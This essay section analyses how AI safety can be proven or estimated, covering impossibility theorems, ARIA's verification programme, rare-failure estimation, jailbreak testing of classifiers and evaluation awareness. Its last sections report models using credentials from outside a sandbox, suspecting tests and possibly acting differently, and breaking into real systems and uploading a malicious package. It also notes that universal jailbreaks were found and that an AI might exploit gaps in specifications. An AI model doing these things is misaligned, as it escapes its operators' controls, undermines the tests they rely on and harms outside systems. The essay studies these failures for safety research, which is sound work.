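Agarwal also tested a small network with two inputs and 32 hidden neurons. The interval method certified up to 49% of the region where the output was supposed to be at least 0.5, and failed on larger parts. A full proof may still be possible, because splitting the region into smaller pieces usually tightens the method's bounds on the output. But the network reached only 95% accuracy on a grid of test points, so the property may be false in places.

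The trilemma is still useful as advice. Agarwal recommends that anyone making a safety claim state which of the three properties they gave up. For dangerous systems, completeness is the natural one to give up, because certifying an unsafe system could kill people, whereas rejecting a safe one costs money.

*Limitations on Safe, Trusted, Artificial General Intelligence* (Panigrahy and Sharan, 2025) proves that no system can be safe, trusted and an AGI at the same time. Under the paper's definitions, a system is safe if it never makes a false claim, though it may say "don't know", and trusted if people assume that it is safe. It is an AGI if it has some chance of solving every problem that a human can provably solve.

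Panigrahy and Sharan's proof uses a program that asks the AI whether the program itself will always stop. If the AI says yes, the program runs forever, and otherwise it stops at once. A safe AI can't say yes, because that answer would be false. So the program stops, and anyone who trusts the AI can prove it, but the AI can't say so. A truthful person has the same trouble with the question "Will you answer no to this question?", although a bystander who trusts her can work out that she won't answer no. Panigrahy and Sharan say they aren't arguing for human superiority, and that a system could still solve a vast number of interesting problems. The failure is also one of generality rather than safety, since an AI that says "don't know" to a trick question about itself does no damage.

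They prove a similar result for calibration. Suppose an AI always finishes its own calculation, and whenever it says "halts" or "does not halt" with some probability, that probability is within 0.25 of the true one. Then there is a program that provably halts at least 99% of the time, but about which the AI never gives an answer. This definition of calibration applies to each program separately, so it is much stricter than the ordinary one, which only has to hold on average.

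*The Alignment Trap* (Yao, 2025) argues that verification becomes infeasible just as society needs it most, because as AI systems grow more capable, people will tolerate fewer failures and the systems will be harder to check. Its main complexity result is that verifying perfect safety is coNP-complete for sufficiently flexible systems, which makes it about as hard in the worst case as exactly verifying ReLU networks.

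In response to the usual objection about worst cases, Yao argues that a capable AI would search for them. But this confuses two kinds of worst case. An adversary may choose the worst input to a system, and a proof covers that input. The complexity result concerns the system that is hardest to verify, and developers choose which system to build unless they let a hostile AI design it. Yao accepts that developers could keep verification feasible by limiting what their systems can do.

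Yao also claims that the safe settings of a network's parameters have zero volume, so training will almost never find them. This argument works only for networks on the very edge of safety. If a network's output stays well within the limit on every permitted input, it also stays within the limit after any small enough change to its parameters, so the safe settings have nonzero volume. In Yao's sample of 50,000 random policies, 186 (0.372%) met the safety threshold. Safe policies can be rare among random ones and still be designed deliberately, just as students routinely write correct sorting programs although almost no random string of characters is one.

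A safety certificate for an AI system may not apply after the system modifies itself. *The Unverifiability of Artificial General Intelligence (AGI) Alignment, Static and Dynamic* (Gumbau Mezquita, 2026) treats self-modification as a rule that turns each program into its successor. The rule can be almost any that turns at least one safe program into an unsafe one. The paper proves that no algorithm can then decide, for every program, whether the next modification will leave its safety status unchanged. The proof applies Rice's theorem to the property of keeping the same safety status.

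The paper then concludes that nobody can predict whether a program known to be safe will stay safe, unless its behavior has stopped changing. This doesn't follow from the theorem. A rule that replaces every program with the same unsafe one meets the theorem's conditions, but anyone can predict that it will make a safe program unsafe.

More importantly, developers can have a system install a new version only if it comes with a checked proof that the version meets the specification and keeps this installation rule. If the first version is safe, every later version is then safe too. The theorem doesn't apply because such a rule never turns a safe program into an unsafe one. Gumbau Mezquita counts methods of this kind as a sacrifice of generality, and they do limit the system, which must forgo improvements that it can't prove safe. The theorem does rule out certifying a system once and then letting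 it modify itself without restriction.

The paper also argues that using one AI to supervise another doesn't help, because an adequate supervisor would have to be just as general and so just as hard to verify. That may be true of a supervisor that has to predict the other system's behaviour, but a proof checker can be far simpler than the systems whose proofs it checks.

### ARIA's change of course

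ARIA's £59 million Safeguarded AI programme has been the most direct attempt to put Guaranteed Safe AI into practice. David Dalrymple, the paper's first author, designed it. Under its original thesis, from early 2024, the programme aimed to show that advanced AI could do valuable work in safety-critical fields under mathematical guarantees. This would help build agreement that developers should deploy powerful AI only through "gatekeepers", systems that verify its outputs before anyone acts on them.

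The programme has since dropped or postponed much of this. In November 2025 it cancelled the second phase of its machine-learning work, which would have funded a team to train specialised AI for writing models and proofs. In ARIA's interview *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple said he would more likely than not have selected no team, because he now expected ordinary frontier models to gain many of the necessary abilities anyway. According to Ammann, who has since taken over as director, the £18 million set aside for this work went to software tools for modelling and proof.

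ARIA then cancelled a planned second round of funding for physical applications, although first-round projects continued. According to the programme's web page, ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*, the round was supposed to demonstrate a safer way to deploy AI than a general-purpose chat service. That made sense if companies might keep high-risk AI from the public, a hypothesis ARIA considers falsified. Ammann's thesis of May 2026 adds that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely. The programme now aims to make society more resilient, starting with cybersecurity. It invited bids until July 2026 from teams to verify security-critical components and from others to attack them.

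ARIA cancelled the larger demonstration before it took place, so there is no evidence from it about whether guarantees for physical systems are possible. This history does show that the gatekeeper plan has a non-mathematical weakness, in that a gatekeeper protects people only from AI whose operators agree to use one.

### When proofs become cheap

Cybersecurity suits formal proof unusually well, because the world model can be nearly exact. A firewall handles messages made of bits, and its designers can describe every possible message. As a precedent, Ammann cites a programme by the American defence research agency DARPA. Its verified components, such as a small operating-system core called seL4, withstood sustained attacks by expert testers on real vehicles, including a manned helicopter. In the past, the effort of writing such proofs grew too fast for large systems. ARIA hopes that AI will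 change this. Dalrymple's leading idea for a demonstration was a verified firewall for connections between power stations, water systems and other infrastructure.

The best evidence so far that AI can do this work is Claude's proofs about 123 open-source libraries, which cover specific security properties of existing code. Writing new software is also getting much faster. In an example Ammann cites, Claude Opus 4.6 rebuilt a 16,000-line bioinformatics toolkit without help, a job that would have taken people an estimated two to 17 weeks. But Ammann's thesis describes what the programme aims to achieve with AI-written verified software and doesn't yet report results. It is too early to say how well the approach works for large new systems.

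If proofs become easy to produce, much of the difficulty will move to the specifications. Ammann expects this, writing that trust "concentrates into the specs and surrounding assumptions". Suppose a specification for a sorting program requires only that the output be in order. A program that always returns an empty list meets it, and a proof checker will accept a proof that it does. Dalrymple points out that a proof checker is harder for an AI system to cheat than a set of tests, because a proof has to cover every case. But an AI trained to produce accepted proofs would still have a reason to look for gaps in the specification.

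AI can also help write specifications, which creates a new risk. In Delgrange's proposal, a language model revises the delivery robot's specification when a corridor turns out to be blocked, and a verifier then checks the new plan. If the revision accidentally weakened the rule against collisions, the verifier would approve a plan that the original rule forbids. People would have to review such changes, which might arrive faster than they can read them. Ammann wants tools that show reviewers hidden assumptions and surprising cases, and direct their attention to the decisions that matter.

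Some of those decisions aren't technical, such as how much risk of a blackout is acceptable and who should lose power first. Dalrymple and colleagues say that such criteria should ideally come from collective deliberation. Somebody also has to confirm that the system in use is the one the proof describes, which Ammann lists among the open problems.

Still, moving the difficulty from the program to the specification reduces it. A specification is often much shorter than the program it describes, so people have less to review. Specifications are also easier to test when proofs are easy to produce. The designer of the sorting program could ask for a proof that the output always has as many items as the input, and the attempt would fail and expose the gap in the specification. This works for any consequence that someone thinks to check, but not for a danger that nobody has thought of.

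## Can rare failures be bounded without a proof?

Developers who can't prove that a system is safe might still justify deploying it by showing that it almost never fails. The $3/n$ rule implies that plain testing takes too many trials to show this when the acceptable failure rate is very low. Researchers have therefore looked for ways to estimate failure rates that are too low to measure by direct sampling. Safeguards that hold up under attack provide another kind of evidence, although any test provides weaker evidence if the system can recognise that it is being tested.

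### Making failures more common

Importance sampling is a standard way to estimate the chance of a rare event. Testers alter the system or its inputs so that failures become common, then give each failure a weight that corrects for the alteration. If an outcome $x$ has probability $p(x)$ in normal use and $q(x)$ after the alteration, then

$$P(\text{failure}) = \mathbb{E}_{x \sim q}\left[\frac{p(x)}{q(x)}\,F(x)\right],$$

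where $F(x)$ is 1 if $x$ is a failure and 0 otherwise.

Suppose a coding agent issues a command that deletes a customer's database in one run out of a million. Testers alter the agent so that it issues the command in a tenth of its runs. They then weight each deletion by 0.000001/0.1, or 0.00001. In 1,000 runs they see about 100 deletions, so their estimate is 100 × 0.00001 / 1,000, which is one in a million. The typical error is about 10%, and plain sampling would need about 100 million runs to match it.

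Suppose the agent can also delete the database with a faulty clean-up script, which it runs nine times in a million. If the alteration makes the script much rarer, say one run in a billion, the testers will almost certainly miss it. They will again estimate one in a million, although the true rate is ten in a million, and their data will not reveal the mistake. The formula is still correct on average, but only because about one in a million sets of 1,000 runs would include the script and produce an impossible estimate of about 9.

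Wu and Hilton (2024), in *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, tested importance sampling on language models with one, two and four layers. As a harmless stand-in for a failure, they used the event that the model's top prediction for the next token was a chosen target token. They drew inputs at random, for instance from the tokens common in Python code, and chose targets for which this event had a probability between one in a billion and one in 100,000. To find the true probabilities, they ran each model about 4.3 billion times on each kind of input. They then allowed each method only 65,536 runs to estimate them.

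The method altered the inputs and left the model unchanged. One version made each input token more likely if it tended to raise the target's score. The other moved through possible inputs by changing one token at a time, so it could find combinations of tokens that mattered together. Both beat plain sampling, and the second did better on the larger models.

Chatbots also generate their words partly at random, so the same request can produce thousands of refusals and then a harmful answer. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) sent 313 harmful requests to five open models, without any jailbreak. Here are the results for four of them.

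| Model | Requests answered harmfully in one standard reply | Requests answered harmfully at least once in 10,000 tries |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo 3 7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

To estimate such rates from fewer samples, the researchers made an unsafe version of each model by shifting its internal activity in a direction linked to harmful answers. They needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than plain sampling, and could estimate a rate of about one in 10,000 from 500 samples. The method requires access to the model's weights and a program that classifies answers as harmful or harmless, which can make mistakes.

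Angell and colleagues also found that harmless rewording could change the risk by several orders of magnitude. Phi-4 had about a one-in-a-million chance of giving a harmful answer to a question about spreading xenophobic attitudes. The estimate was 19% for a paraphrase that made no attempt to trick the model. A low failure rate on one prompt is therefore weak evidence about the same request worded differently.

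The most efficient results so far come from Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*. They retrain a copy of the model to produce the rare event, with a penalty for departing too far from the original. Most of their tests used events whose probability they could calculate another way, such as a chosen token appearing somewhere in a 50-token text. When the true probability was between one in 100 million and one in ten million, about 1,100 samples were typically enough to estimate it within a factor of ten 95% of the time, while plain sampling needed 92 million. Even with retraining counted, the new method was more than 800 times as efficient as plain sampling. The sampler from *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026), which adapts methods from statistical physics, found no events rarer than about one in 100,000.

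The largest model in these tests had only about 2.6 billion parameters, because checking the estimates takes so much computation. A bigger obstacle is that, as Yang and colleagues warn, their diagnostics can look fine while the method misses an important group of failures, such as the clean-up script. Retraining also needs a signal that rises as the model gets closer to the event. For a token, its probability is such a signal, but it's less clear what would work for subtle sabotage. These methods can show that a system is more dangerous than it looked, but a low estimate isn't an upper limit on the risk.

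### Extrapolating from near misses

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, start from the same observation that a query can have a small chance of producing a harmful answer. They measure this chance for a few hundred test queries and use the riskiest ones to predict what a much larger number of queries would contain. If $Q(n)$ is the risk of the worst query to expect among $n$, their forecast takes the form

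$$-\ln Q(n) \approx C\,n^{-k},$$

where $C$ and $k$ come from fitting a line, on suitable scales, to the ten riskiest test queries. The formula follows from extreme value theory, the statistics of record floods and other maxima, under fairly general conditions.

For example, suppose the worst of 100 queries has a one-in-100-million chance of producing a harmful answer, and the worst of 1,000 has a one-in-10,000 chance. With ten times as many queries, the number of zeros in the odds has halved from eight to four. If each further tenfold increase halves it again, the worst of 10,000 queries will have a 1% chance and the worst of 100,000 a 10% chance. A developer who sent each of the 1,000 test queries once would probably see no harmful answers.

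Measuring such small probabilities by repeated sampling would take too many samples, so in most experiments the researchers calculated the probability of one specific harmful reply directly from the model's token probabilities. When they used 900 queries to forecast the highest such probability among 90,000, 86% of the forecasts about misuse were within a factor of ten of the actual value. The tests included Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a much more capable model than those used for importance sampling. In the main misuse tests, 34% of the forecasts were too low, which is more dangerous than being too high because it understates the risk.

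The forecasts assume that the queries in use come from the same source as the test queries. Jones and colleagues didn't study attackers who adapt to the model's replies. Their largest extrapolations covered about three orders of magnitude, which is less than the gap between thousands of test queries and billions in use. The pattern could also break if the worst failures have a different cause from the near misses. A model with a secret trigger might behave normally on every query without the trigger, and then the ten riskiest test queries would not reveal it.

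### Understanding instead of sampling

Importance sampling doesn't work if nobody can find an input that causes the failure. Wu and Hilton give the example of a model that computes SHA-256, a cryptographic function that turns any input into 256 random-looking bits. Nobody knows how to find an input that gives a particular output, but we can still estimate the probability of that output as one in $2^{256}$ by treating the bits as random.

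Their alternative, activation extrapolation, works on the numbers inside the network just before it chooses a token. The method splits these numbers into two parts for each input, then combines every first part with every second part. About 65,000 real runs therefore yield about 4.3 billion artificial ones, and the estimate is the share of these in which the network would choose the target token. In the experiments, this did better than plain sampling but worse than importance sampling. The method makes the two parts uncorrelated but treats them as independent, which is a stronger condition. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) points out that this can bias the estimate.

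A more rigorous approach is to turn an understanding of how the network works into a short proof. Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, trained 151 tiny one-layer transformers to find the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. A computer can prove a network's accuracy by trying all of the about 17 million possible inputs. But the researchers had also worked out that the networks attended much more to larger numbers and copied the number that got the most attention, and they used this to write shorter proofs.

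| Type of proof | Proven accuracy, on average | Arithmetic operations |
|---|---|---|
| Try every input | 99.9% | 140 trillion |
| Check the network's three main parts separately | 95.3% | 34 million |
| Also use how the parts find the largest number | 70.2% | 2 million |

The shorter proofs take millions of times less computation but give much weaker guarantees. They are weaker because of what Gross and colleagues call structureless errors, which are small leftovers in the network that don't fit the explanation. If there are 100 such errors, each equally likely to add or subtract 1, their sum is typically about 10, but a proof has to allow for 100. In a deeper network, this overestimate compounds from layer to layer.

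Later work has reached larger models without overcoming this problem. *Interactions between crosscoder features* (2026) shows how to build such a proof automatically, where researchers previously had to write one by hand for every model and task. It uses a crosscoder, a tool that breaks a network's activity into simpler features. On a 33-million-parameter model that writes children's stories, the method gave a meaningful limit for a single layer but not for the whole model. *BlockCert* (2025) certifies parts of TinyLlama, which has about 1.1 billion parameters, but explicitly claims no guarantee over all the inputs of a real language model. Even the 95.3% figure is far too weak to support a claim about rare failures, because it allows an error rate of nearly 5% for networks that are wrong less than 0.1% of the time.

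ARC wants to use an understanding of the network, as a proof does, without assuming the worst about the parts that remain unexplained. A heuristic argument assumes that these parts are unrelated unless there is a known reason why they aren't, so it would estimate the sum of the 100 leftovers at around 10. ARC's *Competing with sampling* gives an example in which a catastrophe requires three conditions, each with a one-in-a-million chance. If the conditions are independent, the chance of a catastrophe is one in $10^{18}$. Three million samples are enough to estimate that chance, because testers can measure each condition separately.

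The estimate relies on the three conditions being independent. If some common cause makes all three true together once in a billion inputs, the estimate is too low by a factor of a billion. The argument for backup software had the same weakness. ARC responds that any such connection has a structural explanation, which an estimator could take into account if someone found it. ARC conjectures that for every type of network, there is a method that uses such explanations and estimates at least as well as sampling with the same amount of computation.

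These methods would never assume that untested inputs resemble tested ones. If a program returned 1 on 100 inputs, the estimator would count those 100 results but draw no conclusion about the rest unless the program's structure gave a reason to. This would be useful for evaluating a model that behaves well only in tests.

So far, the best results are for untrained networks with random weights. ARC's team moved to these simpler networks after its work on language models, according to the talk *Low probability estimation*. In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) calculate how each layer changes the statistical distribution of the inputs, without running any samples. On networks with four hidden layers of 256 neurons, they estimated probabilities 100 times lower than sampling could estimate with similar compute,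 with a typical error below 30%.

Their accuracy guarantees don't cover trained networks, which are the ones that matter for safety. In *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, an ARC researcher says the organisation doesn't fully understand even one non-trivial case of finding a network's structure and feeding it to an estimator. He adds that continued failure at this would be "a huge red flag". ARC hopes eventually to record a model's structure as training creates it, estimate the probability of a catastrophe, and train the model until that estimate is low enough.

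### What tested safeguards achieve

None of these methods yet gives a trustworthy limit on the failures of a leading model, so developers rely on safeguards and test them with attacks. One of the best documented is Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers*, described in early 2025. One classifier checks what the user sends, and another checks the model's answer as the model writes it. Anthropic trained both on artificial examples generated from written rules about what to allow and what to block. The classifiers reduced the success rate of a set of automated attacks from 86% to 4.4%. They raised the refusal rate on ordinary traffic by only about 0.4 percentage points, but required about 24% more computation.

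People also spent an estimated 3,000 hours attacking an earlier prototype without finding a universal jailbreak, a single approach that defeats the safeguards on a wide range of forbidden questions. By the $3/n$ rule, this suggests that similar attackers would need at least 1,000 hours on average to find one. When Anthropic then invited the public to attack an updated version, 339 people spent about 3,700 hours on it and one of them found a universal jailbreak. The first 3,000 hours were therefore evidence that such a jailbreak was hard to find, but they did not show that none existed.

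In January 2026 Anthropic described a successor, *Constitutional Classifiers++*, which screens every exchange with checks that use little compute and sends only suspicious ones to a check that uses more. It refused 0.05% of ordinary traffic. A few weeks later, researchers from the UK AI Security Institute reported a fully automated attack that could produce universal jailbreaks against Constitutional Classifiers. The attack triggered many warnings while searching for jailbreaks, so they recommended monitoring for patterns across many requests. This supports Barak's view that detecting attackers matters more than refusing them.

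The institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* of December 2025 compared two models released six months apart. The time experts needed to find a universal jailbreak for biological misuse rose from about ten minutes for the earlier model to more than seven hours for the later one. But the institute had found universal jailbreaks in every system it had tested. The 40-fold increase is substantial and would deter many casual users, but it doesn't set a limit on the failure rate, and seven hours is little compared with the months that a weapons project would take.

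### Does capability bring robustness?

Some of these weaknesses may persist even as systems become more capable. The best Go programs are far better than any human and have trained against strong opponents, yet researchers found simple strategies that beat them. *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (Tseng et al., 2024) then tested three defences: training on positions from known attacks, repeated rounds of attack and retraining, and a different type of network. Some stopped the known attacks, but none withstood an attacker newly trained against it. Most of the new attacks were variations on the old one.

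The evidence on language models is more mixed. *Scaling Trends in Language Model Robustness*, by Howe and colleagues, found that larger models weren't consistently more robust by default, though they gained more from training against attacks. For every model in the study, attackers could improve their results with less extra compute than defenders could. *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness* (OpenAI, January 2025) was more encouraging. Many attacks succeeded less often when reasoning models spent longer on a problem, and some almost never succeeded. There were important exceptions, and extra thinking can't help much if the rules the model is meant to follow are unclear.

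Reliability can also lag behind capability when there is no attacker. In November 2026, Kelly and colleagues at Google published *Humanity's First Exam*, a set of 544 questions that are easy for people. The five best models got 96% to 98% right on a single try. When the researchers required right answers across repeated tries and close variants of each question, the average fell to 86%. Independent errors alone could produce a drop of this size, since a model with a 3% chance of error on each try would get five in a row right 86% of the time. But an agent doing a long task faces a similar problem, because it has to get many easy steps right in a row.

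The exam probably exaggerates how often models fail on everyday questions, because Kelly and colleagues built it from questions that some model had got wrong. Visual perception accounted for 73% of the errors, and extra reasoning helped much less with these than with text. Only a model's worst performance matters for a claim about rare failures, and Kelly and colleagues argue that ordinary benchmarks hide it by measuring the best a model can do.

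### When a model suspects a test

All these tests rely on a system behaving the same way when nobody is testing it. In December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute published *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor*. In one of its tests, a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation.

Suppose a model always behaves well when it suspects it is being tested. If it suspects this in 96% of 10,000 trials, only the other 400 show how it behaves when it doesn't. With no failures in those 400, the $3/n$ rule gives an upper bound of 0.75% on the failure rate, compared with 0.03% if all the trials had counted. The bound would be weaker still if the 400 were unusual, for example because they were easier.

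A model that suspects it is being tested may not behave differently, and it may have the same suspicion in real use. *Eval Awareness vs. Eval Paranoia* (2026), by someone who builds alignment tests full time, argues that frontier models are less aware of testing than people think. A model that suspects a test almost everywhere can't use its suspicion to tell when it is safe to misbehave. Testers therefore need to know how often the model suspects a test in ordinary use as well as during tests.

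Good test results are hard to interpret when a model may behave differently outside tests. According to a Help Net Security report of November 2026, Mythos 5.2 used credentials or files from outside a deliberately weakened sandbox in 3.1% of test scenarios, compared with 39% for the earlier Mythos 5. That is a large improvement if both models behave the same way outside tests. But Mythos 5.2's outputs also expressed suspicion of being in a test more often than those of other recent Claude models, which Anthropic says makes its real-world behaviour harder to predict.

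Reading a model's reasoning is one way to notice such suspicion, but it is becoming less reliable. The institute reports that models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning and can better control what their reasoning reveals when asked to. It also says that other methods can't yet fully replace visible reasoning.

Wu and Hilton suggest a way around the problem without relying on what the model writes. Developers could define a distribution of inputs broad enough to give every situation the model might meet in use at least a small probability, then estimate the chance of a catastrophic action across that distribution. If the model classified only one input in a billion as real use, the estimate would have to be accurate far below one in a billion. This is one reason ARC works on estimating very small probabilities.

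### When the test is real

Mistaking a real system for a simulation can be just as dangerous as the opposite mistake. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) describes four cases in which Claude models broke into real outside systems during security tests. The testers had told the models they were in a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected the models to the internet. In one case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. CNN and The Indian Express reported that models from Meta and Google had also entered real companies' systems during tests.

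Anthropic found no attempt at concealment in its four cases. It still judged the behaviour misaligned, because the models discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and pursued their tasks recklessly. The isolation of the test environment was a safeguard, and it failed in the same situation in which the models were least cautious. Multiplying the two failure rates as if they were independent would have underestimated the risk.

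Better calibration might have helped, provided the models acted on it. An agent that is 99% sure it's in a simulation should still refuse to attack if a real break-in would be more than 99 times as bad as failing the exercise. That calculation protects people only if the 99% is accurate. A model that has seen thousands of simulations and very few real emergencies has had little chance to learn to tell them apart.
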